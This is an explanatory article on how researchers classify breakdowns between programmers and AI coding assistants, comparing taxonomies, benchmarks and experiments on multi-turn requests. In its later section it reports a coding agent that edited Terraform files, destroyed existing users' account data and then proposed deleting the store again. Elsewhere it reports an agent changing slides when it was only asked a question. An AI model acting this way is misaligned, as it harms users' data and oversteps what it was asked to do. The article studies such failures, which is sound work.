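# How conversational breakdowns between programmers and AI assistants are classified

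## What counts as a breakdown between a programmer and an assistant

An AI coding assistant is a program that answers a programmer's written requests with code and explanations. It runs on a large language model, a system trained on huge amounts of text to produce more text. Some assistants only reply in a chat window, while coding agents also open files, edit them and run commands on the programmer's computer. With both kinds, the programmer asks for something, reads or runs what comes back, and writes again. The conversation can go wrong over several rounds even when no single reply looks bad.

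Suppose a programmer asks an assistant for a Python function that reads a file of orders and adds up each customer's total. The programmer explains that the function can use only Python's standard library because nobody can install extra packages on the server where it will run. The assistant writes a working function. The programmer then asks for "Ada" and "ada" to count as the same customer, and the assistant adds a line to do so. When the programmer complains that the function is slow on large files, the assistant rewrites it using pandas, a package for handling tables. The new version is much faster, but it groups customers by their names exactly as typed, so "Ada" and "ada" count as different customers again. It also fails on the server because pandas isn't installed there. The programmer pastes the error into the chat, and the assistant replies with the command to install pandas.

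Each of those replies is a reasonable answer to the message before it. Programmers use pandas to speed up table code, and installing a missing package is the usual fix for that error. But after four requests, the programmer has a function that cannot run where it needs to and has lost a feature that worked half an hour earlier.

### The vocabulary

A turn is one user message and the assistant's reply, so the example has four turns. An agent's reply can be very long, since the agent may read files, edit them and run commands many times before it hands back control. In *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026), a collection of almost 18,000 recorded agent sessions, the longest 0.1% of turns last about an hour or more. A connected series of turns is called a conversation, or a session when the assistant is an agent. The transcript is its written record. An agent transcript usually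 includes the commands and file edits, but it leaves out whatever the programmer thought or did in another window.

A breakdown is a point where the exchange stops serving the user's purpose and needs repair. To study many breakdowns, researchers write a taxonomy (an organised set of categories) and a codebook (the definitions of those categories and the rules for applying them). Annotators, who may be people or language models, then read transcripts and attach a label (the name of a category) to a turn or a longer stretch of conversation.

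A little notation helps to show where a breakdown sits. Ghassel, Li and Zhu (2025), in *Detect, Explain, Escalate*, write a conversation as

$$D = (u_1, s_1, u_2, s_2, \dots, u_n, s_n),$$

where $u_i$ is the user's message in turn $i$ and $s_i$ is the reply. Everything on the table when the assistant composes its reply, which means all the earlier turns plus the new message $u_i$, is the history, $\mathcal{H}_i$ for short.

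In the pandas example, the problems with $s_3$ and $s_4$ appear only when a reader compares them with all of $\mathcal{H}_3$ and $\mathcal{H}_4$, respectively. A reader who compared each $s_i$ only with $u_i$ would pass all four replies.

### Breakdowns and bugs

A bug is a fault in the code that makes the program do something other than what it should. Many breakdowns involve a bug, as the return of the two Adas does, but either can occur without the other.

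A bug can occur without a breakdown. Suppose the first version of the function mishandles refunds, but this month's file has none. The programmer gets the right totals, says thanks and leaves. The bug may hurt somebody next month, but nothing in the conversation needed repair.

The reverse case, in which the code works but isn't what the developer wanted, turns up often enough in real transcripts. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a developer who asked whether a page of trending memes could have pagination. The agent built infinite scroll, where more items load as the reader moves down, and called it pagination. The developer's next message asked how to get to the next page. As far as the transcript shows, the scrolling itself worked. *Programming by Chat* (2026), a study of 11,579 sessions in code editors, calls a user message an "Alignment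 Correction" when it redirects the assistant because its output runs but misses the intent.

Some statistical evidence also suggests that violating a developer's explicit constraint and writing faulty code are distinct problems. Tang and colleagues calculated a "lift" for pairs of failures, which is how often both occur in the same session divided by how often they would if they were unrelated. The lift for these two was 0.71, so they occurred together 29 percent less often than expected by chance. Some of that gap may come from the mix of tools. Constraint violations made up a larger share of failures in command-line sessions, and faulty code a larger share in editor sessions, which alone would make the two occur together less often. Still, the figure does not support treating forgotten instructions as just another sign of an assistant that writes bad code.

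### Three definitions and the evidence they require

"Needs repair" leaves open who decides that repair was needed, and on what evidence. Three research traditions have settled this differently.

Researchers on conversational systems wrote about breakdown long before programmers chatted with language models. *The Error Is the Clue*, a 2003 workshop paper by Martinovsky and Traum, looks at cases where the machine departs massively from what the user expects and wants of a conversation, rather than at individual errors. *The Dialogue Breakdown Detection Challenge*, by Higashinaka, Funakoshi and colleagues, turns the idea into an annotation task and defines dialogue breakdown as a situation in which users cannot proceed with the conversation. In its example, a chat system says that it is nice to go shopping alone, and a few lines later that it is fun to go shopping with somebody. Annotators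 read a dialogue up to one of the system's remarks and choose between three labels: easy to continue, difficult to continue smoothly, or difficult to continue. They answer as if they were the user and do not predict whether the dialogue broke down afterwards.

People who did not take part in the conversation vote on whether a dialogue breakdown occurred. For the test data of the October 2015 challenge, thirty people voted on every system remark because individual judgements varied so much. *ChatChecker* (2025), a framework for testing dialogue systems, still uses the same labels and counts a turn as a breakdown when most annotators chose either of the two worse ones. Ghassel and colleagues also describe a cruder test for whole conversations. For example, a call to a service line counts as failed if the user hangs up or asks for a human.

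All this suits systems whose mistakes are obvious. *An Automated Testing Framework for Conversational Agents* (Atefi and Alipour, 2019) gives the example of a user who mentions the heat and is asked about favourite film genres. Language models seldom fail like that. *Can LLMs identify and repair ruptures?* (Lee, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), which is about mental-health chatbots, points out that in older scripted systems a mismatch with the user showed up as an irrelevant reply or a stalled dialogue, whereas a language model gives a fluent, plausible answer despite the mismatch. The same seems true of code. The programmer can continue after the pandas rewrite, so an observer asked only how easy it is to continue would have little reason to call it a breakdown.

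Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use the term "interaction smells" for latent obstacles that keep an exchange from converging on a result and disrupt the developer's flow (*An Empirical Study of Interaction Smells in Multi-Turn Human-LLM Collaborative Code Generation*). An exchange can have such a smell without stalling. The word comes from software engineering, where Kent Beck coined "code smell" in the 1990s and Beck and Fowler popularized it in *Bad Smells in Code*, a chapter of the 1999 book *Refactoring*. Fowler defines a code smell as "a surface indication that usually corresponds to a deeper problem" (quoted in Bergmann, *Code smells, explained*, 2026).

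Zhang and colleagues borrow the word "smell" without discussing the analogy, which fits only in part. A smell in code may turn out to be harmless. *Code Smell*, a page on the programmers' wiki where Beck first used the phrase, calls it a hint, not a certainty. *LLM Code Smells* (2026), a catalogue of poor practices in software that calls language models, likewise describes code smells as practices that lower quality without necessarily being bugs. A vague request is a smell in this sense, since the assistant may guess right. But the list of interaction smells also includes replies that leave working code unable to compile, where the harm has already occurred. The analogy does hold for the kind of evidence used, since in both cases a trained reader recognises a pattern in the record, whether or not the person who was there noticed anything.

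Tang and colleagues studied 20,574 agent sessions and counted a developer-agent misalignment only where the developer's later messages reveal it, by correcting the agent, rejecting its work or reporting that something failed. This pushback must concern something the developer instructed or evidently intended, and each case must be supported by word-for-word quotations with turn numbers. Because a complaint in turn 8 may make sense only alongside an instruction from turn 3, they record episodes that span several turns instead of labeling each turn separately. They do not count cases where the developer discards the code or fixes it by hand without saying so in the chat.

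Annotators of dialogue breakdown see $\mathcal{H}_i$ and $s_i$ but nothing later. Annotators of interaction smells read the whole conversation and use their own judgment. A reply counts as a misalignment only if the developer objects to it in $u_{i+1}$ or a later message. In the pandas example, the rewrite in turn 3 becomes a misalignment only when the programmer pastes in the error. If the programmer had closed the window and gone back to the old version instead, the rewrite would not have been counted.

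One of Zhang and colleagues' real conversations shows further differences between the definitions. A user asked for a Python script to send an email formatted in HTML, the markup language of web pages, through a proxy, an intermediate server that relays the traffic. The assistant's script built the HTML message correctly but left out a step, so the proxy had no effect. The user then told the assistant to use a proxy tunnel. The assistant reworked the connection, again incorrectly, and also reduced the message to plain text. This leaves two failures to judge, the ineffective proxy in turn 1 and the lost formatting in turn 2. Zhang and colleagues chose the example for the lost formatting; the other verdicts in the table come from applying each definition to the case.

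| Failure | Dialogue breakdown | Interaction smell | Misalignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy has no effect (turn 1) | Probably not: the user can carry on | No: there is no earlier turn for the reply to violate | Yes: the user's next message asks for a correction |
| HTML formatting disappears (turn 2) | Probably not, for the same reason | Yes: the reply broke something that worked | Only if the user objects in a later message |

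Two careful researchers could each report one failure in this transcript but be counting different ones. Breakdown rates from different studies may therefore not be directly comparable.

### Three categories and nine subtypes

The scheme that the following sections examine most closely is Zhang and colleagues' taxonomy of interaction smells, which they derived by sorting real conversations by hand. It has three categories, and each comes down to a question about a turn:

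- User intent quality: was the request good enough to act on? The subtypes are ambiguous instruction and incomplete instruction.
- Historical instruction compliance: did the reply keep to what the user had asked for earlier? The subtypes are must-do omission and must-not violation.
- Historical response violation: did the reply respect what the assistant itself had produced earlier? The subtypes are signature mismatch, cross-turn inconsistency, partial functionality breakdown, code rollback and repetitive response.

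User intent quality is about $u_i$, the message the assistant has to answer. Historical instruction compliance compares the reply $s_i$ with the user's earlier messages $u_1, \dots, u_{i-1}$, and historical response violation compares it with the assistant's earlier replies $s_1, \dots, s_{i-1}$.

The pandas rewrite shows how the categories apply and where they overlap. The programmer never withdrew the rule about the standard library, so it still applied in turn 3, and breaking it was a failure of instruction compliance. The two Adas are harder to classify. Their return broke the programmer's instruction to count them as one customer, but it also damaged earlier output, because the assistant's previous code had counted them correctly. Zhang and colleagues used multi-label coding, which lets annotators put several labels on one turn, so both labels can apply. Most people would probably say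 that the programmer should not have to repeat the rule about packages when complaining that "it is slow", though one could argue that the request was incomplete without it.

The scheme leaves out the most obvious comparison, between $s_i$ and the request $u_i$ that it answers. If an assistant misunderstands a clear request in turn 1 or answers it with broken code, that is not an interaction smell, which is why the dead proxy doesn't count as one. Seven of the nine subtypes can occur only if there was an earlier turn. The scheme is therefore mainly a taxonomy of problems that arise from earlier turns, and it doesn't cover everything that can go wrong.

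### What a score for the final code leaves out

Most benchmarks for coding models, the standard sets of tasks developers use to compare them, run tests on the resulting program and don't assess the conversation. A common measure is pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts at a problem passes. There is good reason to use tests, since they are inexpensive to run, repeatable and hard to dispute, but they miss breakdowns in several ways.

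Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) note in *Regression Accumulation in Multi-Turn LLM Programming Conversations* that most multi-turn coding benchmarks test only the latest request, so a model can look successful in turn $t$ while it breaks requirements from turns 1 to $t-1$. To measure the effect, they turned 542 small Python problems into conversations of eight requests each, such as adding input checks, then caching, then restructuring the code, and re-ran the original problem's tests after every turn. Across six models, between 40 and 73 percent of the tasks lost behaviour that had worked earlier in the conversation. The models date from 2024 and 2025 and the requests followed a fixed script, so the percentages are a poor guide to how often a present-day assistant does this in ordinary use. Whatever the rate, benchmarks that test only the latest request will miss these regressions, but this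 is the easiest blind spot to fix because re-running the old tests reveals them.

Tests of a program's behaviour don't detect violations of some instructions. If a programmer tells the assistant not to use pandas, a rewrite that uses it will still run without errors on a test machine that has pandas installed. Nor do these tests show whether the assistant explained a change before making it, or left a file alone, as requested. People still care whether the assistant follows such instructions. *SWE-IF* (2025) compared 31 models and found that a score combining code correctness with adherence to non-functional instructions predicted human preferences substantially better than either measure alone.

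A final score also leaves out how the session reached its result. If the programmer in the example writes two more irritated messages and finally gets a fast function that uses only the standard library, the code earns full marks despite the earlier failed run on the server and the repeated explanations. In Baumann and colleagues' sessions, an LLM judge, a language model that scores transcripts in place of a human annotator, gave 87.5 percent of the sessions at least 50 points out of 100 for overall success. Yet users pushed back in 45.7 percent of turns and interrupted the agent in another 4.5 percent. Fifty points is not a high threshold, and some corrections are a normal part of refining work, but the success rating alone would not show that users were objecting about every other turn.

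*Interactive Evaluation Requires a Design Science* (2026) argues that a coding agent should be judged on the full interaction, and that benchmarks which report only whether the issue was resolved don't show how well the agent diagnosed the problem, how it recovered from mistakes, or what else it disturbed. *SWE-Together* (2026), a benchmark of 109 tasks rebuilt from real sessions between users and agents, scores the correctness of the final code separately from the corrections the user had to make along the way. Two agents that produce the same program can therefore receive different scores.

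## User intent quality: ambiguous and incomplete requests

Zhang and colleagues sort poor requests into two subtypes. An ambiguous instruction has several possible readings, and the assistant cannot tell which one the user means. An incomplete instruction leaves out something the task requires, such as a package version, the structure of the data or how to handle extreme values, so the assistant has to make an assumption to answer. Neither is common in the real conversations they labeled. The share was 3.84 percent for ambiguous instructions and 4.39 percent for incomplete ones, compared with 38.35 percent for must-do omission, the most frequent subtype.

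Zhang and colleagues illustrate ambiguity with a user who was writing network programs in the programming language Go. The conversation had already covered REST, a common style of web service in which a program sends a request and gets one answer, and GraphQL, a query language for such services. In turn 4 the user told the assistant to "write a streaming API client". An API is the interface through which one program uses another, and "streaming" means that data keeps arriving over an open connection. Programmers do this in several incompatible ways, of which Zhang and colleagues list four: ordinary web responses sent in pieces, Server-Sent Events (one-way updates in a standard format), WebSocket (a channel on which both sides can send at any time) and reading a log from a message queue. A client written for one of these won't work with a server that offers another. The assistant could infer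 the programming language from the earlier turns, but not the protocol. Those turns may also add another possibility, since GraphQL has its own mechanism for live updates.

In their example of an incomplete request, a user typed only "create table Asst_referee_mast". A database table needs named columns, each with a type such as text or whole number. The assistant followed common naming habits and created the columns referee_id, referee_name and country_name. In turn 2 the user supplied the data, in which the third column held numeric country codes such as 1205 and 1206. The assistant had correctly guessed that the column concerned countries, but it got the content and type wrong.

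### Telling the two apart

Annotators can separate ambiguous requests from incomplete ones by writing down the question a careful assistant would ask before starting. The question for the streaming client is "Which of these do you mean?", and the user answers by choosing. The question for the table is "What are the columns?", and the user answers with facts the assistant could not have listed in advance. Some requests fit either description. If a programmer says "sort the customers" and the file holds names and totals, one annotator could say the phrase has two readings and another that the sort column is missing. Multi-label coding lets annotators apply both labels.

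The request "Create a table Asst_referee_mast with a whole-number key referee_id, a text column referee_name and a whole-number column country_id" is neither ambiguous nor incomplete, because it has one sensible reading and contains what the assistant needs to write the command. Yet it doesn't say how long a name can be or whether a referee may lack a country. Zhang and colleagues define an incomplete instruction as one from which the model cannot derive "a unique and correct solution" without assumptions. Taken literally, this definition would make nearly every request incomplete, since every request leaves some details open. It makes more sense to count a missing detail only when the plausible answers lead to results that the user would treat as different and there is no obvious default.

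*Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) presents a benchmark for spotting underspecified requests. In each conversation, the user reveals the requirements of a small task one per turn, and a fixed rule labels the request underspecified until the user has stated every requirement on a list. Eight annotators checked the 504 generated conversations and found a systematic defect. The lists included requirements that only confirmed what a reader would have assumed by default, so the rule labeled some requests underspecified when they already contained enough information. After repairs and deletions, 423 conversations remained. People who classify real transcripts can make the same mistake, because a detail that the user adds in turn 3 looks, in hindsight, like something missing from turn 1.

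### Whether a short request is a failure

The argument for counting such requests as breakdowns is that the assistant has to guess whatever they leave open in order to produce code. In the table example, the guess turned out to be wrong one turn later. The user had the data and could have prevented this by adding one more line to the request. The label also marks the earliest point at which anyone could have avoided the problem, before any code existed.

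However, many developers don't treat a request as a finished specification. In the editor sessions that *Programming by Chat* covers, developers' corrections and reports of symptoms both repaired faulty code and introduced previously unstated constraints, so the requirements emerged over the whole conversation. For example, a developer may not know that infinite scroll is unacceptable until they see it on the screen. On this view, a short first request is a normal way to start, and calling it poor quality means judging it as if it were a requirements document.

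Users also omit some details deliberately. Baumann and colleagues label each session with a user type, including the "vague requester", who underspecifies tasks and leaves decisions to the agent. If a user doesn't care which streaming protocol the client uses, a request that doesn't name one is complete. But the transcript may look the same as that of a user who has a strong preference and forgot to state it.

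The design of the tool matters too. *Feedback by Design* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examines why people give chat assistants such poor feedback, often no more than "wrong", when they give each other useful feedback at work and in class. Interviews with 16 regular users revealed four barriers: common ground, verifiability, communication and informativeness. The researchers had 20 people work on two tasks, one with ChatGPT and one with an interface designed to lower those barriers. The same people gave better feedback, and gave it more often, with the new interface, so at least part of the vagueness does not come from the user. The study concerns comments on a reply, not first requests, and its participants did much besides programming. But the paper cites earlier work by Zamfirescu-Pereira and others in which even technically skilled people struggled to turn their goals into an effective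 first message.

Whether a request is complete also depends on what the assistant can see. Zhang and colleagues studied chatbot conversations, in which the assistant had only the text in the window. A coding agent that received the streaming request could open the project, find the server's code and see which protocol it uses. The same five words would then be enough, and choosing the wrong protocol would be the agent's fault for not checking the code.

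The label fairly describes the request, since "streaming API client" has at least four readings. A count of such labels is much weaker evidence of how often users make mistakes, because it combines careless omissions, deliberate omissions, and details that nobody could have supplied in advance.

### The gap as a cause and the wrong guess as a symptom

Tang and colleagues avoid part of this dispute because they record the request and the reply under separate headings. "Underspecified instruction" is a cause: the developer's request left meaningful room for interpretation, and the agent filled it wrongly. It takes in both of Zhang and colleagues' subtypes, along with requests that contradict themselves, which were too rare for a category of their own. "Misread developer intent" is a symptom: the agent acted on a wrong interpretation of what the developer wanted. (Both belong to a larger scheme,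 which a later section covers.)

Misread intent appears in 26.95 percent of the study's misalignment episodes, and an underspecified instruction is the cause in 44.10 percent of those. About 12 percent of all episodes therefore carry both labels. Underspecified instructions cause 15.36 percent of all episodes, so roughly three quarters of those involve misread intent.

The 44.10 percent partly reflects how the codebook defines misread intent, not only why agents misunderstand people. The codebook defines it as a case where "the request left interpretive room and the agent filled it incorrectly", which is almost the definition of the cause. Anyone who applied that wording strictly would expect the cause in nearly every such episode. The lower figure suggests that the language model that assigned the labels didn't count some small gaps as causes, or chose other causes that fit better.

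In one episode published by Tang and colleagues, an agent misread a request that had no serious gap in it. A developer asked "why is slide 2 showing landscape". The agent assumed landscape was unwanted and changed the shape of the slides, and the developer then said that the whole presentation should be landscape. The developer had asked for an explanation, which the agent could have given without more information. Tang and colleagues attribute the misreading to the agent exceeding its scope.

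The pagination breakdown, in which the agent built infinite scroll, is blamed on the request. The full request was "could we paginate?", and when the developer asked how to reach the next page, the agent replied that the page already had "infinite scroll pagination" and that there was no need to navigate by hand. "Paginate" could mean either page links or continuous loading here, and the agent defended its own reading even after the developer's question had made the other one likely.

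Both messages are phrased as questions. The agent treated each as an order to change something, and only the developer with the slides objected to that. The wording alone doesn't show whether a question is a request, so judging whether the agent misread it depends on what the developer says next. The two schemes also differ in how much they depend on that response. If the agent had guessed right and built page links, annotators of interaction smells would still have labeled "could we paginate?" an ambiguous instruction, but Tang and colleagues would have had no episode to record.

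### An experiment with split instructions

Neither set of labels shows how much harm comes from giving requirements bit by bit, because in real conversations the people who do so may also have harder tasks. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) removed that difficulty by giving models the same tasks both all at once and bit by bit. They started from people's tendency to say no more than they must, and from earlier work on public chat logs that had found minor and severe gaps in requests about equally often.

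They took instructions from existing benchmarks for six kinds of task: Python functions, database queries, commands to other programs, school mathematics, table captions and summaries of long documents. They used a language model to help split each instruction into pieces, then checked and edited every piece by hand. The first piece always states the general aim, and each of the others adds one detail. One benchmark problem asks for a function that detects whether a bank balance ever falls below zero. In the split version, the user first asks for a function "to find out if account is ever <0". Later messages specify the input (a list of transactions), the starting balance (zero) and what the function should return, and two more give examples. Most programmers would assume a starting balance of zero, so that piece matters less than some of the others and resembles the padding that the annotators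 of *Knowing When Not to Answer* objected to.

A small language model played the user and revealed at most one piece of the request per turn. It chose the piece that best fit the conversation, so it could answer if the assistant asked about a missing detail. The assistant was not told that the request would arrive in parts. Whenever it offered a full solution, the program scored it, and the conversation ended when a solution was correct or the pieces ran out. The best attempt counted, which if anything favored the split version.

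Fifteen models did each task in three conditions: with the original instruction, with the instruction split over several turns, and with all the pieces in a single message as a bulleted list. Their scores with the bulleted list averaged 95.1 percent of their scores with the original, so the rewording did little harm. When the instruction was split over several turns, their scores fell by 39 percent relative to the original, averaged over models and tasks. For the Python functions alone, the average loss was about 29 percent, calculated from the published scores.

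Laban and colleagues then divided the loss into two parts. They ran every instruction ten times per model and condition. If $S$ is the set of scores from those runs, from 0 to 100, and $P_{90}$ and $P_{10}$ are its 90th and 10th percentiles, then

$$A = P_{90}(S), \qquad U = P_{90}(S) - P_{10}(S).$$

$A$, the aptitude, is how well the model does in its good runs, and $U$, the unreliability, is the gap between its good and bad runs. Splitting the instructions lowered aptitude by 16 percent on average and raised unreliability by 112 percent. For GPT-4.1, one of the strongest models in the test, aptitude fell from about 82 to 71 and unreliability rose from about 14 to 47. The models could often still solve the tasks, but their success varied much more from one conversation to the next.

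A further test bears directly on the question of blame. Two models also did four of the tasks with reminders of what the user had already said. GPT-4o scored as follows:

| What the user's messages contain | Average score |
|---|---|
| The original instruction in one message | 93.0 |
| All the pieces in one message | 90.9 |
| One new piece per turn | 59.1 |
| One new piece per turn, with all earlier pieces repeated each time | 65.3 |
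| One new piece per turn, then a final message with all the pieces | 76.6 |

In the last row, the assistant ends up with the same message that scored 90.9 on its own. According to the version that Laban and colleagues published at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2026, this message also says that the earlier solutions were wrong. The score is still 14 points lower. The request is complete by then, so the remaining loss must come from what the conversation already contains. Laban and colleagues point to the assistant's premature solutions, which assume details it hasn't yet been given and which it keeps relying on afterwards. Incomplete requests made these premature solutions possible, but a model that had waited would have had the same information as in the second row.

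The size of the effect in ordinary use is less certain, because real users don't follow a script in which each message adds one fact and the last completes the task. Laban and colleagues think that real losses are probably larger, since people also change their minds, misuse terms and give up. They also tried splitting 31 instructions into fewer pieces and found a large drop in performance with only two, although they had chosen unusually complex instructions for this test. *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026) objects that the original study shuffled the pieces at random and so produced incoherent requests, such as one that changes a variable before defining it. In the conference version, however, the simulated user picks the next piece to suit the conversation. The resulting order may still differ from one a person would choose, so the 2026 paper's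 proposal to keep the pieces in a logical order is a sensible control.

Newer models do somewhat better. The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy* describes a rerun by Laban's team in which the average loss was 33 percent instead of 39, and some models lost only 10 to 20 percent on the Python tasks. Part of the overall improvement may come from a difference in baselines. The article gives the bulleted list as the baseline, while the 39 percent is relative to the original instruction. Against the bulleted list, the first study's loss would have been roughly 36 percent. The strongest models of late 2026 are newer than those in the rerun and may lose less.

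The choice of baseline can reverse the result. *SCB* (2026) repeated the test with spoken conversation on four commercial systems, and all four scored 5 to 25 percentage points lower with split instructions than with the pieces in one message. But GPT-4o Realtime scored higher with split instructions (76.6 percent) than with the original wording (70.0 percent).

### Asking before answering

If early guesses cause the problems, an assistant could ask a question first, but agents seldom do. In Baumann and colleagues' recorded sessions, Claude Code, the most common agent, stopped to ask for clarification in about 3 percent of turns, far less often than users pushed back. This doesn't mean that questions would have prevented most of the pushback. In Tang and colleagues' data, underspecified instructions caused only about 15 percent of misalignments. The most common complaint was that the agent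 had broken a constraint the developer had already stated, so the agent had no need to ask about it.

Questions also cost the user time. Let $p$ be the chance that the assistant guesses wrong, $c_w$ the cost of a wrong guess and $c_q$ the cost of a question. Asking pays when

$$p \, c_w > c_q.$$

The median Claude Code turn in Baumann and colleagues' sessions lasts about 20 seconds. If the agent guesses wrong half the time, it wastes ten seconds per turn on average, and reading and answering a question could easily take as long. A user may even prefer a quick wrong version of the table, because it shows what the request left out. But the longest turns run to about an hour, and at that length even a 5 percent chance of a wrong guess wastes almost three minutes on average. $c_w$ also includes more than running time. If a wrong first answer lowers the quality of later ones, as it seems to in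 the split-instruction experiment, $c_w$ can be much larger than the 20 seconds spent on the guess.

When Laban and colleagues warned models that the conversation would probably be underspecified and take several turns, scores rose by only about 1 percent. *Found in Conversation* (2026) tests a training method instead, using five small models of 3 to 14 billion parameters, and measures how much of the performance lost on Laban and colleagues' split instructions it recovers. Developers can also write the requirements down. In the sessions studied in *Programming by Chat*, 6.85 percent of messages concerned documentation, and some developers used planning documents to carry their intentions from one session to the next. Tools such as GitHub's Spec Kit and Amazon's Kiro formalize this practice by having the agent work from a written specification.

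Zhang and colleagues recommend that the assistant check each request before writing any code, hold back vague ones and ask the user about them. The tool they built and tested instead has GPT-4o compare the new request with the instructions still in force, repair any inconsistencies automatically and pass a checklist to the model that writes the code. That may work well when the answer is in the earlier turns. For the referee table, the column types were nowhere in the conversation, so the tool could only replace one guess with another.

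Neither classification has a category for an assistant that fails to ask for clarification when it should. Zhang and colleagues apply the label to the user's message, regardless of what the assistant does next. Tang and colleagues discard any claim that the agent "should have asked first" unless the developer expressed that preference, which keeps the annotators' own preferences out of the data.

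## Compliance with earlier instructions

An assistant can break a requirement that the user stated several turns earlier. Zhang and colleagues divide these failures into two types. A must-do omission is a reply that leaves out something an earlier message required, such as a particular output format. A must-not violation is a reply that does something an earlier message ruled out, such as using a banned library or editing code the user wanted left alone. In the conversations they labeled by hand, the share was 38.35 percent for must-do omissions and 3.22 percent for must-not violations.

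In an example of a must-do omission, a user wants a Python model that predicts house prices and lists the steps: collecting the data, cleaning and preparing it, choosing useful inputs, training the model and evaluating it. The assistant explains each step. In turn 2 the user asks for "the Python code for that", and the assistant writes a program that leaves out the cleaning step and so doesn't handle missing values or outliers.

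In the must-not example, a user opens with rules for a persona called DevBot. DevBot must not label its code blocks with the name of a programming language or repeat a program's import statements (the lines that load other packages). It must explain a solution before writing code. If the user pastes material without a direct instruction, DevBot must not act on it and should answer only "Received". The assistant confirms the rules. The user then pastes the code of a desktop program with a reminder not to repeat the imports. The assistant rewrites the program, labels the block as Python, repeats the imports and explains nothing.

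Zhang and colleagues list the rule about explaining first among the broken prohibitions, although it requires DevBot to do something. Users can phrase many rules either way. "Use only the standard library" and "don't use any other packages" require the same code, but an annotator who goes by the wording would put violations of the two rules under different subtypes. Users presumably also ask for things far more often than they forbid them. The gap between 38 percent and 3 percent is therefore poor evidence that assistants handle prohibitions better than positive requirements.

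### Which instructions are in force

Before an annotator can say that a reply breaks an earlier instruction, they have to know which earlier instructions still count. Let $N_t$ be the constraints that the user states in turn $t$, and $W_t$ the earlier constraints that the message $u_t$ withdraws or replaces. The set of earlier constraints in force when the assistant composes its reply $s_t$ is then

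$$C(1) = \varnothing, \qquad C(t) = \bigl(C(t-1) \cup N_{t-1}\bigr) \setminus W_t .$$

The reply fails if it breaks at least one instruction in $C(t)$ that applies to it. A rule about comments in code, for example, doesn't apply to a reply without code, and "Just explain this time" doesn't apply to later replies, even if the user never withdraws it.

Zhang and colleagues' checklist tool keeps a similar list, though their definition isn't worded this way. The tool drops temporary and superseded instructions, and when two conflict, the later one takes precedence. In *Dead text or binding clause?*, Zhu (2026) defines the idea precisely for a coding benchmark. Each constraint comes with a small program that checks it, and withdrawing a constraint removes it from the set in force but keeps a record that it once applied.

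The following invented conversation shows the bookkeeping.

| Turn | The user writes | Earlier instructions that still bind | The assistant's reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "Turn my temperature log into a weekly report. Put a comment above every function. Write dates in the report as day/month/year." | None | A script that does all this |
| 2 | "Why is Tuesday missing? Just explain this time, don't change the code." | Comments; day/month/year | An explanation without code |
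| 3 | "OK, fix it. And make the dates year-month-day from now on." | Comments | A corrected script with comments and the new dates |
| 4 | "Will this run on a Mac?" | Comments; year-month-day | "Yes" |
| 5 | "Add a function that finds the hottest day." | Comments; year-month-day | A new function with the right dates and no comment |

The request to leave the code alone expired after turn 2, and the user replaced the date format in turn 3. The only failure is the missing comment in turn 5, a must-do omission. An annotator who treated every instruction as permanent would count five failures: the missing comment, plus the edits and the new date format in both turn 3 and turn 5.

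Real users rarely write "this time" or "from now on". If a user says "keep it short" in turn 2 and gets a long answer in turn 6, the annotator has to decide how long the user meant the instruction to last, which the transcript may not show.

An assistant can also make the opposite mistake and keep following an instruction after the user has withdrawn it. Zhu had a scripted user ask for several extra helper functions and, after some unrelated turns, withdraw the request for one of them. The model then had to solve a small Python task. A model with 8 billion parameters still wrote the withdrawn function in 1.1 percent of cases when the user had made two such requests, and in 40.3 percent when the user had made eight. Two stronger models never wrote it in about 600 runs each.

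When an assistant writes a function after the user has withdrawn the request for it, the label for the mistake depends on what the user said. If the user said only that the function was no longer needed, writing it adds clutter but breaks nothing in $C(t)$. If the user said to stop writing it, the withdrawal is also a new prohibition, and the reply is a must-not violation.

### How explicit a constraint has to be

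Zhang and colleagues' definition of a must-do omission covers constraints "explicitly declared" in earlier messages, yet they call the cleaning step in their own house-price example an implicit constraint. The user named the step as part of a plan, not as a rule. Whether the example concerns an earlier instruction is also debatable. In turn 2, the user asked for "the Python code for that", where "that" refers to the whole plan, including the cleaning step, so the assistant failed to deliver what the current message requested.

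Tang and colleagues have a stricter written rule. Their codebook reserves "developer constraint violation" for instructions that the developer stated "literally and visibly in the evidence". Their example doesn't clearly meet that standard. A developer wanted users to be able to log in without a password. The agent edited the project's Terraform files, which describe cloud infrastructure as code, and the changes replaced the store of user accounts and destroyed existing users' data. The developer told the agent that changing the account store was the wrong solution and had wiped out the data. The agent then proposed changes that would have deleted the store again.

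According to the published description, the agent violated a constraint that "should have been inferred" once the loss of data was visible. None of the quoted messages contains an earlier instruction to preserve the accounts. The first attempt therefore counts as a violation only if an agent must assume, without being told, that developers want to keep their users' accounts, which is a sensible assumption. The second attempt is easier to classify, because the developer's complaint about the first amounts to an order not to repeat it.

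The episode also shows the limits of one of the paper's safeguards. The language model that labeled the episodes attributed this one to a failure to follow a clearly stated instruction and marked the transcript as direct evidence of that cause, as it did for 94 percent of the episodes with the same cause. The mark evidently doesn't guarantee that anybody had stated the instruction.

If unstated expectations count as instructions, $C(t)$ has no obvious limit. Programmers expect code to run, existing features to keep working and data to stay intact, so nearly any bug would violate an instruction. Much of what Zhang and colleagues classify as damage to the assistant's earlier responses would also count as a failure to follow instructions.

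The count rises as well. Suppose an assistant meets each constraint 95 percent of the time, independently of the others. With $n$ constraints to meet, the share of replies that break at least one is

$$1 - 0.95^{\,n},$$

which is about 10 percent for two constraints and 34 percent for eight. An annotator who reads six unstated expectations into a conversation would more than triple the failure rate of the same assistant. Neither Zhang and colleagues nor Tang and colleagues report how many of their cases rest on inferred constraints, so nobody can correct their totals for this.

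Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues (2026), in *Do They Do as They Are Told?*, take the narrow reading further than either. They study context files such as AGENTS.md, where developers write standing instructions for a project. Coding agents load these files at the start of every session. The study includes an instruction only if the file states it directly, it prescribes a concrete behavior, and the files the agent produces or changes show whether the agent complied. Voria and colleagues then turn each instruction into a script that checks the agent's commits, the sets of changes it saves to the project. Anyone can rerun the script and get the same result. But the method excludes DevBot's rule about explaining first, because a commit doesn't show what the agent wrote in the chat beforehand.

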